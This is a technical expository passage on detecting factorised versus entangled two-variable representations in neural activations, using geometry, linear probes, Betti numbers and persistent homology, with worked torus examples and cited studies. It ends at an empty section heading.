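# Detecting factorised and entangled representations from the shape of neural activations

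## Two variables in one activation space

Neural networks, artificial and biological, often have to keep track of two variables at once, such as the orientations of two lines seen a moment ago, or the number of sentences since a text last changed language and the number since it last changed topic. A factorised representation holds each variable in its own part of the network's activity, and that part stays the same when the other variable changes. In an entangled or joint representation, the response to one variable depends on the value of the other. A network's patterns of activity form a geometric object. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience try to tell the two kinds of representation apart from the shape of this object, including its holes, its dimension and the arrangement of its cross-sections.

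### Activation vectors and the shapes they trace

For a given input, each unit in a layer of a neural network outputs one number. In a fixed order, these numbers form an activation vector, which is a point in a space with one axis per unit. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) gives the usual reason for studying the whole vector, which is that some single neurons match a recognisable concept but many do not, and most neuroscientists hold that information is spread over many neurons. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, the vector studied is usually the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to.

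As the variables of interest range over all their values, the activation vectors trace out a set of points called the activation manifold. A manifold is a set that looks, up close, like a piece of a line, a flat sheet or a higher-dimensional counterpart, though the word is used a little loosely here. If a network stores one angle, the manifold is normally a closed loop, because a full turn leads back to the start, and with two angles it is normally a surface. Real networks also respond to many other variables, so experimenters average over these or subtract their effects before looking at the shape.

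The intrinsic dimension of a manifold is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on it. Its embedding dimension is the number of linear directions it occupies in activation space. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, illustrate the difference with a ring. One angle specifies any position on the ring, so its intrinsic dimension is one however it bends. A flat ring occupies two linear directions, and a warped one occupies three or more. They cite recordings from head-direction cells in mice, which track the direction the animal faces. The activity of these cells lay on a ring so twisted that its embedding dimension was much larger than one.

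Researchers usually estimate the embedding dimension with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the activation vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that carries most of the remaining variance, and so on. The estimate is the number of directions needed to reach a chosen share of the total variance, often 80% in neuroscience. For a flat circle in a layer of a thousand units, PCA finds two directions that each carry half the variance, and the rest carry none. Because PCA uses only straight directions, its count can be well above the intrinsic dimension.

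### Factorised, overlapping and joint codes

Call the two variables *a* and *b*, and write x(a, b) for the activation vector that the network produces at those values. The code is this map from pairs of values to vectors. It is factorised if

x(a, b) = f(a) + g(b), with f and g in orthogonal subspaces.

A subspace is a line, a plane or a larger flat space through the origin, and two subspaces are orthogonal when every direction in one is at right angles to every direction in the other. (A constant offset does not matter, so one subtracts the mean activation first.) Because the activation is a sum, changing *a* from a₁ to a₂ shifts it by the same vector, f(a₂) − f(a₁), for every value of *b*. Orthogonality means that this shift has no component in the subspace that encodes *b*.

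A joint code has a further term:

x(a, b) = f(a) + g(b) + h(a, b),

where h depends on both variables at once and no choice of f and g can absorb it. Finding h takes only averages. With the overall mean already removed, average the activations over all *b* at each *a* to get f, average over all *a* at each *b* to get g, and h is what remains. Its variance as a fraction of the total is the interaction share, which is zero for a perfect sum.

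A code can be a sum f + g, with no joint term, and still not be factorised, because the two subspaces overlap or are not at right angles. We call such a code overlapping. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) measure additivity and orthogonality separately, and find that neither holds fully in the image encoders CLIP, SigLIP and DINO. A sum of one term per concept explained roughly 0.4 to 0.6 of the variance after rescaling, against 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The average cosine between directions for different concepts was about 0.09 to 0.12, where zero would mean right angles.

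Language models provide a cleaner example of overlap. In *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) gave ten models documents that switched language every three sentences and topic every four. They then examined how a middle layer represented the number of sentences since each kind of switch. The interaction share averaged 10.1%. About half of that is probably sampling error, since the same procedure gave 5.2% on surrogate data with an exactly additive structure. But the planes representing the two counts were clearly not orthogonal. The smaller of the two angles between them averaged 53.9°, compared with 79.7° for unrelated planes in the same space.

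One possible reason for such slants is that the network has to represent many features with few units. Bau's lecture describes experiments at Anthropic on small networks with this constraint. When the features were rarely active and the network had a nonlinearity, it learned to represent more features than it had dimensions, and the features' directions were no longer all at right angles to each other. This is called superposition.

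### Five codes for two angles

Two angles that each cover the full circle, in every combination, are enough to show all of these cases. The interaction shares below assume that all pairs of angles are equally common.

| Code | Coordinates | Class | Interaction share | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat torus | (cos a, sin a, cos b, sin b) | factorised | 0 | none |
| Doughnut torus | ((2 + cos b) cos a, (2 + cos b) sin a, sin b) | joint | 10% | none |
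| Tensor code | (cos a, sin a, cos b, sin b, cos a cos b, cos a sin b, sin a cos b, sin a sin b) | joint | 33% | none |
| Vector-sum disc | (cos a + cos b, sin a + sin b) | overlapping | 0 | which angle is which; more when the angles are opposite |
| Angle-sum circle | (cos(a + b), sin(a + b)) | joint | 100% | everything except the sum |

The flat torus, or Clifford torus, is the plain factorised case, in which f(a) traces a circle in the first two coordinates and g(b) traces a circle in the last two.

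The doughnut torus is the surface of a ring in three dimensions. Its formula is ((R + r cos b) cos a, (R + r cos b) sin a, r sin b), where R is the distance from the centre of the hole to the middle of the tube and r is the radius of the tube. The table uses R = 2 and r = 1. Angle *a* runs around the hole and *b* around the tube. The code is joint because expanding the formula gives terms in cos a cos b and sin a cos b. These terms have a variance of 0.5 out of a total of 5, so the interaction share is 10%. The surface is topologically the same as the flat torus, but Cueva, Ardalan and colleagues (2021), in *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables*, stress that it treats the two angles unequally. The loop that *a* traces has radius 3 when *b* is 0° and radius 1 when *b* is 180°. One variable can therefore triple the scale of the other even when the interaction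 share is only 10%, so a low share alone is weak evidence for a factorised code.

The tensor code contains the flat torus unchanged and adds every product of an *a*-coordinate and a *b*-coordinate. These products account for a third of the variance.

The disc and the angle-sum circle come from research on networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) shows that the disc is a linear projection of the flat torus, made by adding the first coordinate to the third and the second to the fourth. Its two circles lie in the same plane, which is the greatest possible overlap. The pairs a = 0°, b = 90° and a = 90°, b = 0° both land on (1, 1). Any two opposite angles land on (0, 0), so all that can be recovered from that point is that they are opposite.

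The angle-sum circle maps far more pairs (a, b) to the same point than the disc does. Its coordinates contain only products, as in cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. Averaging over either angle with the other fixed gives zero, so f and g are zero. A network can build the disc by adding the two circles, but it has to multiply their coordinates to build the angle-sum circle.

Overlap does not have to lose anything, though. Take the flat torus and tilt the plane of *b* towards the plane of *a* until they meet at an angle φ:

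(cos a + cos φ cos b, sin a + cos φ sin b, sin φ cos b, sin φ sin b).

The shape is the flat torus at φ = 90° and the disc at φ = 0°. Information is lost only at 0°, where the shape collapses completely. At every larger angle, both variables can be recovered exactly, for instance by reading *b* from the last two coordinates, then subtracting its contribution from the first two to recover the other variable.

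### Code, data statistics and decodability

Whether two variables are statistically independent depends on the data, not on how the activations encode them. The flat torus is the same map whether its two angles vary freely or tend to rise together. However, some data can make it impossible to identify the code. If *b* always equals *a*, every term in *b* is also a function of *a*, so the activations trace a single loop and can't be used to tell a sum from a product. A test of the code therefore needs many combinations of values, including ones that are rare in ordinary use.

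The statistics of the training data may still influence which code a network learns, but the independence of the variables is a poor guide to the outcome. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) studied when each neuron comes to depend on just one variable in linear autoencoders, networks that reproduce their own input. Activations had to stay non-negative and use little energy. Suppose two uncorrelated variables each run from −1 to 1. Two separate neurons each need a constant of 1 to keep their activity from going negative, which takes 1² + 1² = 2 units of energy. A single neuron that adds the variables needs a constant of 2 if both can be −1 together, which takes 4 units, so separate neurons are more efficient. If that corner of the data is removed so that the sum never drops below −1.2, the shared neuron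 needs only 1.44 units and becomes the more efficient choice. In the paper's experiments, removing one critical data point flipped the outcome, while a standard measure of statistical dependence failed to predict it. These linear codes are always sums f + g, so the result shows when f and g share neurons, but not when joint terms form. In nonlinear networks, which can form joint terms, removing corners from the data also caused more mixing than adding correlations that left the corners in place.

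Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, reach a related conclusion for next-token prediction. They trained small transformers on sequences from five hidden processes. A factorised code is sufficient there when the processes are conditionally independent, meaning that once the current token is known, each process's state updates independently of the others. This condition can hold even if the processes influence one another and have correlated states. The transformers learned factorised codes when the condition held, and early in training they favoured such codes even when it did not.

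Decodability is a separate matter again. A linear probe is a fitted weighted sum of the activations that tries to recover a variable, and its success shows that the information is present in a linearly readable form. For the five codes, with all pairs of angles equally common, the best possible probes do as follows:

- On the flat torus and on the tensor code, probes recover the sine and cosine of both angles perfectly, though one code is factorised and the other joint.
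- On the doughnut torus they recover sin b perfectly, explain 8/9 of the variance of cos a and sin a, and explain none of the variance of cos b.
- On the disc they explain half the variance of each sine and cosine.
- On the angle-sum circle they explain nothing about either angle.

A linear probe scores zero for cos b on the doughnut, but a nonlinear readout can recover the value exactly because the distance from the central axis is 2 + cos b. The tensor code is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on probes, because they score perfectly on both variables while missing the third of its variance that lies in joint terms.

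### "Disentangled" and "abstract"

"Disentangled" and "abstract" are close in meaning to "factorised", and usage varies across the literature. In the glossary of *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, Ostojic and Fusi (2023) treat "disentangled" and "factorised" as synonyms for a code that represents two variables along orthogonal directions, so that the representation of one is invariant to the other. They call a representation "abstract" if it enables generalisation with respect to certain variables.

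In *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2025) adapt these into stricter definitions. An abstract representation encodes each variable linearly and in approximately orthogonal directions. A disentangled representation encodes each variable orthogonally, but not necessarily linearly. By these definitions, the flat torus is disentangled with respect to its two angles but abstract only with respect to their sines and cosines, because a linear readout cannot recover an angle from a circle. Neither definition requires each variable to have its own neurons, although some older measures of disentanglement do. If the flat torus is rotated within a large layer, every neuron may respond to both angles (mixed selectivity) while the two planes stay orthogonal.

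Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks on many classifications of the same two noisy variables, then fitted a linear decoder on three quadrants of the variables' range and tested it on the fourth. The median r² was 0.96, compared with 0.97 when the decoder was fitted on all four quadrants, and the angles between the decoders approached 90° as the number of tasks grew. This is good evidence of a linear, nearly orthogonal readout, but it does not rule out joint terms. In the tensor code, for example, the decoders for cos a and cos b use only the first and third coordinates, which are at right angles, so they do not detect the products.

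### Reading and changing one variable at a time

A factorised code lets a later stage of processing read one variable without interference from the other. Jazayeri and Ostojic report in their review that, in the motor cortex of monkeys, signals for preparing a movement and for making it occupy orthogonal subspaces, which could stop preparation from triggering the movement. They also caution that direct evidence that brains use orthogonal linear readouts is lacking.

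The difference is clearer when someone tries to change a variable. On the flat torus, adding (−1, 1, 0, 0) changes *a* from 0° to 90° at every value of *b*. On the doughnut, the same change requires adding (−3, 3, 0) when *b* is 0°. Adding that shift when *b* is 180° moves the starting point (1, 0, 0) to (−2, 3, 0), which is off the surface. The nearest point on the doughnut has *a* at about 124° and *b* at 0°, so the edit overshoots the target for *a* by about 34° and also changes *b* by 180°.

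Overlapping codes are an intermediate case. They still add a part for each variable, so a fixed shift changes one variable correctly at every value of the other. Erasing one variable, however, partly affects the other. With planes at 60°, deleting the plane of *b* also shrinks the circle of *a* to 87% of its radius, although *a* stays readable. The language models with slanted planes behaved broadly in this way. When Zhang and Marin-Llobet pushed activations halfway towards another value of one counter, the decoded value of that counter changed in 47.6% of cases and the decoded value of the other stayed the same in 93.2%. These figures measure what a linear readout recovers, not whether the model's output also changes.

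Additivity also matters for combinations on which a readout was not trained. If the sum holds, the activations for three familiar combinations determine the activation for a fourth: x(a₂, b₂) = x(a₂, b₁) + x(a₁, b₂) − x(a₁, b₁). Uselis and colleagues prove a converse for concepts with two values each. They consider linear readouts trained by gradient descent on a subset of combinations. If these readouts work on all combinations, and give identical probabilities whichever permitted subset they were trained on, the code must be a sum with orthogonal terms. They acknowledge that requiring identical probabilities is an idealisation, but their proof as it stands depends on it.

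A factorised code adds up the dimensions that its variables need, while a code that holds every product multiplies them. For the five processes of Shai and colleagues, the totals are 10 and 242. The extra dimensions can be useful. A linear readout can compute cos(a + b) from the tensor code by subtracting the product of the sines from the product of the cosines, but no linear readout can compute it from the flat torus.

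## What topology can and cannot decide

The flat torus and the tensor code differ in dimension and in what a linear readout can compute from them, but they have the same topology. Topology studies the properties of a shape that survive bending and stretching. These properties stay the same however a network warps its activations, but for the same reason they cannot distinguish a factorised code from a joint one if both keep the two variables. They can show that a code has lost or merged information and, for some kinds of variable, that no factorised code exists.

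### Homeomorphisms and Betti numbers

Two shapes have the same topology if there is a homeomorphism between them, which is a continuous map that pairs each point of one shape with exactly one point of the other and has a continuous inverse. Sansford, Whiteley and Rubin-Delanchy (2025), in *How high is 'high'?*, compare it to bending, twisting or stretching a shape without cutting or puncturing it. A circle is homeomorphic to the outline of a square but not to a line segment, because removing an interior point splits the segment in two, while removing any point from the circle leaves it in one piece.

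Betti numbers count the holes in a shape. b₀ counts connected pieces, b₁ counts independent loops that cannot shrink to a point within the shape, and b₂ counts enclosed voids. Shahidullah (2022), in *Topological Data Analysis of Neural Network Layer Representations*, gives the standard cases. A circle has Betti numbers (1, 1, 0). A hollow sphere has (1, 0, 1), because every loop on it can shrink to a point but it encloses a void. A torus has (1, 2, 1), with one loop around the ring and another around the tube. A filled disc has (1, 0, 0), the same as a single point.

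Homeomorphic shapes have the same Betti numbers, but so do some shapes that are not homeomorphic, such as a disc and a point. In practice, researchers use persistent homology to estimate these numbers from sampled activations. The arguments below assume that the whole manifold is known, without noise.

### The Betti numbers of a product

If one variable ranges over a space X and the other over a space Y, and every combination occurs, the pairs form the product space X × Y. The Künneth formula gives its Betti numbers:

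b_k(X × Y) = Σ b_i(X) · b_{k−i}(Y), summed over i from 0 to k.

In *Algebraic Topology for Data Scientists*, Postol (2024) states the full theorem, which has an extra term for spaces with certain twists. Counting holes with rational numbers or with arithmetic modulo 2 removes this term.

For two angles, X and Y are both circles, with b₀ = b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0:

- b₀ = 1 · 1 = 1
- b₁ = 1 · 1 + 1 · 1 = 2
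- b₂ = 1 · 0 + 1 · 1 + 0 · 1 = 1

Each angle contributes one loop, and the product of the two loops gives the void. With a third angle, the same calculation gives (1, 3, 3) and one three-dimensional hole.

The five codes for two angles then compare as follows.

| Code | Betti numbers | Pairs (a, b) that share one activation vector |
|---|---|---|
| Flat torus | (1, 2, 1) | one |
| Doughnut torus | (1, 2, 1) | one |
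| Tensor code | (1, 2, 1) | one |
| Vector-sum disc | (1, 0, 0) | two at most points, infinitely many at the centre |
| Angle-sum circle | (1, 1, 0) | infinitely many at every point |

The first three codes give each pair of angles its own activation vector, so the vector determines both angles exactly. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues use the three patterns in the table to classify the representations of networks trained on modular addition.

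### Why factorised and joint codes have the same topology

The first three rows are no coincidence. They follow from a general argument:

1. The space of variable values is compact. For a set in ordinary space, this means that it is bounded and contains its own boundary. The pairs of two angles form a compact space.
2. The code is continuous, so a small change in *a* or *b* causes only a small change in the activation vector.
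3. The code is one-to-one, so different pairs have different activation vectors.
4. A continuous one-to-one map from a compact space into activation space is a homeomorphism onto the activation manifold.
5. Homeomorphic spaces have the same Betti numbers.

Every code that satisfies the first three premises therefore has the Betti numbers of the variable space, which are (1, 2, 1) for two angles. None of the premises involves the joint term h(a, b), so it can be zero or make up most of the variance without changing the topology.

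Premise 4 is a standard theorem. Sansford and colleagues prove a version of it (their Lemma 1) for noisy data in which each recorded feature is a random function of a hidden variable. They assume the hidden variable ranges over a compact space, the features change continuously on average, and at least some features differ between any two values of the variable. Under these conditions, the manifold underlying the data is homeomorphic to the space of the hidden variable. In their example, the variable lies on a circle and the manifold is a loop that spans three linear directions.

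Without compactness, a continuous one-to-one map can change the topology. For example, the angles from 0° up to but not including 360° form an interval on the number line. The map from a to (cos a, sin a) is continuous and one-to-one, but it turns this interval, with Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), into a circle, with Betti numbers (1, 1, 0). Its inverse is not continuous because it jumps from almost 360° back to 0°.

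The assumption of continuity usually holds for the network itself, since weighted sums and the common nonlinearities are continuous. It's less clear whether it holds for the variables. The modular addition networks of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues take pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 58, so their activations are, strictly speaking, 59² = 3,481 isolated points. Calling them a torus or a disc means treating them as samples from a continuous surface.

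Betti numbers can test the remaining premise, that the code is one-to-one. If the variables are two angles and the manifold's Betti numbers are not (1, 2, 1), a continuous code must give some different pairs of angles the same activations. The disc and the angle-sum circle differ from the other three codes in this way.

The inference does not work in the other direction. The code (cos 2a, sin 2a, cos b, sin b) traces the same set of points as the flat torus, so it also has (1, 2, 1), but it gives *a* and *a* + 180° the same activation vector. Detecting this requires knowing which value of *a* produced each point. *Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them* (Esmaeili, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) uses the winding number, which counts how often the encoded angle goes round its circle while the true angle goes round once. A homeomorphism requires a winding number of 1 or −1, and here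 it is 2.

Betti numbers are also the same for a barely separated torus and a widely separated one. The flat torus with its two planes tilted to an angle of φ has Betti numbers (1, 2, 1) for every φ above 0°. Its topology changes abruptly at φ = 0°, but the amount of usable information declines gradually as φ approaches 0°. At φ = 1°, the coordinates that separate the torus from the vector-sum disc trace a circle with a radius of only 0.017, while the disc has a radius of 2, so a little noise would make the two indistinguishable.

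### Variables without holes

Many variables, such as brightness or the time since an event, range over an interval and not a circle. A closed interval has Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), and by the Künneth formula so does the square of all pairs from two intervals. If *a* and *b* both run from 0 to 1, all of the following have (1, 0, 0):

- the factorised code (a, b)
- the joint code (a, b, ab)
- the lossy code a + b
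- a constant code that ignores both variables.

For such variables, Betti numbers cannot even show that information is missing. One angle and one interval together form a cylinder, whose Betti numbers are (1, 1, 0). If the code drops the interval, a circle remains, which has the same Betti numbers. They do change if the code drops the angle, because the loop disappears.

### The choice of factors

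A torus has no unique pair of angles. The relabelling from (a, b) to (a + b, b) is continuous and has a continuous inverse, because subtracting the second angle from the first recovers *a*. It is therefore a homeomorphism of the torus to itself. Now take the code

(cos(a + b), sin(a + b), cos b, sin b).

For two angles *a* and *b*, the code (cos(*a* + *b*), sin(*a* + *b*), cos *b*, sin *b*) traces the same set of points as the flat torus, so the two have the same geometry as well as the same topology. The code is perfectly factorised with respect to *a* + *b* and *b*, but with respect to *a* and *b* it is a joint code with an interaction share of 50%, because its first two coordinates depend only on the sum. A test that uses only the set of points cannot determine which description is right.

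The same ambiguity affects methods that recover angles from data. De Silva, Morozov and Vejdemo-Johansson (2009), in *Persistent Cohomology and Circular Coordinates*, describe an algorithm that assigns an angle to every data point for each loop it finds. In a typical run on 400 random points, with some added noise, from a doughnut torus with inner and outer radii of 1 and 3, the algorithm recovered both original angles almost perfectly, one of them in the reverse direction. The doughnut is a joint code, so recovering two angles is not evidence that a code is factorised.

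In *Toroidal Coordinates*, Scoccola, Gakhar and colleagues (2022) show that even independent loops can produce correlated angles. They replace the angles with whole-number combinations that have a lower total energy, where the energy of an angle measures how steeply it varies across the data. On the flat torus, the energy of the combination p·a + q·b is proportional to p² + q². The pair (a, b) has a total of 1 + 1 = 2 and the pair (a + b, b) has 2 + 1 = 3, so the method prefers (a, b). In the relabelled code above, a + b replaces a, and the method prefers (a + b, b). The angles it finds depend on the shape of the data and need not be the variables the experimenter had in mind.

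In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins and colleagues (2018) build this choice into their definition by calling a representation disentangled only relative to a stated way of splitting the possible changes in the world into groups. They point out that changes in an object's colour and position may also split into groups that mix the two. The preferred split has to come from outside the shape, for instance from the labels *a* and *b* attached to each activation.

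### Spaces that are not products

So far, we have assumed that the variable space is a product. When it is not, a global factorised code is impossible, and topology can be used to show this.

A direction in space, such as that of a star, is usually specified by an azimuth and an elevation. The set of all directions is a sphere, which has Betti numbers (1, 0, 1). A product of two one-dimensional variables has Betti numbers (1, 2, 1) if both are circles, (1, 1, 0) if one is a circle and the other an interval, and (1, 0, 0) if both are intervals, so the sphere is not such a product. A code of the form f(azimuth) + g(elevation) cannot represent every direction because of the poles. At an elevation of 90°, all azimuths are the same direction, so f(azimuth) + g(90°) must be the same vector for all of them. Then f is constant, and the code contains no information about azimuth at any elevation.

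A code can have a small interaction share, and so be close to a sum on average, even when an exact sum is impossible. For directions spread evenly over the sphere, the ordinary x, y and z coordinates have an interaction share of 2/3 − π²/16, or about 5%, with respect to azimuth and elevation. That is no more than the 5.2% that Zhang and Marin-Llobet got from surrogate data with no joint term.

The Klein bottle is a twisted version of the torus. A full turn of *a* brings the system back to where it started with *b* reversed, so (a + 360°, b) and (a, −b) are the same state. If f(a) + g(b) encoded these states, then f(a + 360°) + g(b) would equal f(a) + g(−b) for every *b*. Setting *b* to 0° gives f(a + 360°) = f(a), so g(b) = g(−b). The code would then merge *b* with −*b* at every value of *a*, although these are different states.

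Betti numbers detect this twist only when computed with suitable coefficients. According to Postol, the Klein bottle and the torus have the same homology modulo 2, so both have Betti numbers (1, 2, 1). With rational coefficients, the Klein bottle has (1, 1, 0). Shahidullah generated data from a "modified torus" whose formula is that of a Klein bottle, and found one piece and two loops, which agrees with the count modulo 2.

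Postol also describes a shape made of two circles and a hollow sphere, all joined at one point. It has the same homology as a torus in any arithmetic but is not homeomorphic to one. The cup product, an algebraic operation that records whether two loops combine to span the void, distinguishes the two shapes because the loops span the void on the torus but not on the joined shape. A result of (1, 2, 1) is thus consistent with two angles but does not prove that the manifold is a torus.

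The space of 3D rotations is real projective 3-space, whose first three Betti numbers are (1, 0, 0) with rational coefficients and (1, 1, 1) modulo 2. It is not a product of three circles, which would have (1, 3, 3), even though it takes three angles to describe a solid object's orientation. Higgins and colleagues explain that rotations about the x, y and z axes cannot be separate factors because 3D rotations do not commute, so a turn about one axis changes the effect of a turn about another. *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (2020) makes the same point about analogies that combine two changes as a sum f + g, which become ambiguous when both changes are rotations. The analogies work if the whole rotation is one factor and something unrelated, such as the lighting, is the other.

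Rotations also need a minimum number of dimensions. The space of 3D rotations is real projective 3-space, which Batson, Haaf and colleagues (2021) note in *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* does not fit into four dimensions without intersecting itself. De Haan and Falorsi (2018) argue in *Topological Constraints on Homeomorphic Auto-Encoding* that an encoder that keeps such data apart in too few dimensions has to be discontinuous. An ordinary network is continuous, so it either merges some rotations or stretches the space so steeply that close neighbours end up far apart.

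Images have a problem similar to that of the poles. A picture of an equilateral triangle looks the same after a turn of 120°, while most shapes need the full 360°. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021), in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, consider encoders with one subspace for orientation and another for everything else. Suppose one corner of the triangle has a tiny mark. A turn of 120° then produces a slightly different picture, and the orientation subspace has to represent the two pictures by clearly different points, however small the mark is. The encoder's output must therefore change abruptly near every symmetrical image. They prove that, for any finite group of transformations, no continuous encoder can make this split for all possible images.

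In the experiments, standard models separated rotation from other features when the images all showed the digit 4, but failed when the images showed all ten digits. A supervised model trained on 2,000 shapes in all orientations replaced many of them with a stereotyped shape that didn't match. These failures fit the theorem but do not follow from it, because the theorem does not establish how closely a network could approximate that separation. The authors acknowledge that a larger model with more training might do better. The argument also depends on symmetrical images, so it doesn't apply to data without them.

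### How a layer can change topology

A continuous network cannot tear a manifold, but it can merge points. The simplest way is for a layer to lose rank, which for a linear map is the number of independent directions in its output. Many networks use the nonlinearity ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For a fixed set of neurons with positive output, a ReLU layer is a linear map plus a constant, and the rank of that map can differ between regions of input space.

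Applying ReLU directly to the circle (cos a, sin a) gives four cases:

- From 0° to 90° both coordinates are positive, so the layer has rank 2 and leaves the arc unchanged.
- From 90° to 180° only sin *a* survives. The rank is 1 and the arc flattens onto the vertical axis, but each angle still has its own point.
- From 180° to 270° both outputs are zero. The rank is 0 and the whole arc collapses to the origin.
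- From 270° to 360° only cos *a* survives, and the arc flattens onto the horizontal axis.

The result is a quarter circle closed by two straight sides, which is still a loop with Betti numbers (1, 1, 0), although a quarter of the angles have merged. If a layer does the same to both circles of the flat torus, the output has Betti numbers (1, 2, 1), but for 7 in 16 pairs of angles, at least one angle can no longer be recovered. Subtracting 0.8 from each coordinate before the ReLU destroys the loop, because the two neurons are then never active together. The circle becomes two segments that meet at the origin, with Betti numbers (1, 0, 0).

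Beshkov and Einevoll (2024), in *A rank decomposition for the topological classification of neural representations*, analyse such cases in general. They divide the input space into regions according to the rank of the network's local linear map. Only regions of less than full rank can lose their topology. Collapsing a region to a point leaves the Betti numbers unchanged if the region can shrink continuously to a point within itself, as the arc from 180° to 270° can, but collapsing a region that contains a loop can change them. On a torus, collapsing a small patch leaves the Betti numbers at (1, 2, 1), whereas collapsing one whole loop around the tube produces a sphere with two points pinched together, which has Betti numbers (1, 1, 1). A layer can also lose rank without a ReLU. For example, the matrix that adds the two circles of the flat torus to form the vector-sum disc has rank 2, although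 its input occupies four dimensions.

A network can also change topology without losing rank within a region. Esmaeili and colleagues trained networks to encode images of a rotated L-shape on a circle. With two of three random seeds, an intermediate layer formed a figure eight, roughly (cos θ sin θ, sin θ). This curve never loses rank locally, because the point keeps moving as θ changes, but it passes through the origin at both 0° and 180°. That crossing changes the Betti numbers from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 2, 0). ReLU networks can also merge points from different regions of full rank. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, which has rank 1 on both sides of zero but gives x and −x the same output. Beshkov and Einevoll leave changes of topology at the boundaries between regions to future work, so their decomposition does not cover every case.

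Wider layers are less likely to lose rank. Beshkov and Einevoll generated random ReLU layers with between 2 and 100 inputs and outputs, and found that the lowest rank in any sampled region rose with the number of outputs. *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer* (Xie, 2026) determines how wide a random layer must be to keep all possible inputs distinct. With n inputs, at least n neurons must be active in every direction of input space. About half the neurons are active in a typical direction but far fewer in the worst one, so a random layer needs more than 2n neurons. For large layers with independent Gaussian weights and no constants, the probability that all inputs stay distinct jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold width. Xie proves that this threshold lies between 4 and 7 outputs per input, and numerical estimates put it near 6.698. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala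 et al., 2020) shows that 2 outputs per input are enough with structured weights. For example, a layer can output ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) for each input x, and their difference recovers x.

These thresholds are worst cases over all inputs. A manifold of two angles fills only a small part of a layer's input space, so a much narrower layer may keep it intact. Puthawala and colleagues also prove that a network with n inputs and 2n + 1 outputs can be approximated by a one-to-one network. Exact merging in a wide layer is therefore fragile, like the tilted torus at exactly 0°, and in practice the distance between the activations of different pairs matters more.

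In experiments on trained classifiers, topology tends to become simpler in later layers. Shahidullah trained small networks to recognise points on his twisted surface. The shape was recognisable in the first layer with ReLU and in the first two with the nonlinearity tanh, and then broke down. He calls the results preliminary. *Topological understanding of Neural Networks* (Pandey, 2023) reviews larger experiments by Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, in which networks learned to separate two classes of points. Betti numbers fell through the layers, fastest with ReLU and slowest with tanh. This fits the rank argument, since tanh never gives two different numbers the same output, so a tanh layer merges points only if its weight matrix does.

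However, these measured Betti numbers are not exact. In an example from Pandey's review, the values for one class change from (1, 2, 0) in the input to (2, 1, 0), then (2, 0, 0) and finally (1, 0, 0). No continuous map can split one connected piece into two, so the full manifold cannot have gained a second piece. The measured second piece probably appears because the network stretches part of the data so far that neighbouring samples no longer look connected.

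## Estimating topology from sampled activations

Experimenters have only a finite sample of activation vectors from the activation manifold. A finite set of points has no loops or voids, and each point is a separate connected piece. To estimate the manifold's topology, persistent homology joins nearby points and records the distances at which holes appear and disappear as the joining distance grows. Holes in the underlying manifold should last over a wide range of distances, while holes caused by sampling should last over only a narrow range.

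### From points to a barcode

Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, describe the procedure for any cloud of points. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of activation vectors. The later steps use only this distance matrix.
2. Choose a scale τ and imagine a ball of radius τ/2 around every point, so that two balls meet when their centres are at most τ apart.
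3. Build the Vietoris–Rips complex, which is easier to compute than the union of the balls. It has an edge between two points if they are at most τ apart, a filled triangle if all three pairs of corners are, and a solid tetrahedron if all six pairs are.
4. Increase τ from zero and record the scale at which each hole appears (its birth) and the scale at which it fills in (its death). The difference is the hole's persistence.

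A barcode shows each hole as a bar from birth to death, with separate groups of bars for pieces, loops and voids.

If twelve points are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 2 sin 15° ≈ 0.52 apart, so below that scale there are twelve separate pieces. At 0.52, edges between neighbours join the points into a single loop. The loop lasts until √3 ≈ 1.73, when points a third of the way round from each other become close enough to form a triangle across the centre. The barcode therefore has one loop bar, from 0.52 to 1.73. The balls would not cover the centre until τ = 2, but the complex fills the hole slightly earlier because it depends only on distances between pairs of points. A denser sample moves the birth towards zero but leaves the death at √3 times the radius.

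This rule gives the bars of the five codes for two angles. The table is for a very dense sample without noise, so every bar starts near zero.

| Code | Loop bars end at | Void bar ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Flat torus | 1.73 and 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Doughnut torus | 1.73 and 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Tensor code | 2.45 and 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Vector-sum disc | no long bar | no long bar |
| Angle-sum circle | 1.73 | no long bar |

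On the doughnut, the circle around the tube and the narrowest circle around the hole both have radius 1, like the two circles of the flat torus. The doughnut and the flat torus therefore have the same long bars, although the doughnut is a joint code and the flat torus is a factorised one. The circles of the tensor code have radius √2, so its bars are √2 times as long. A flat torus with activations √2 times as large would have the same long bars as the tensor code.

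### Sample size and the length of a bar

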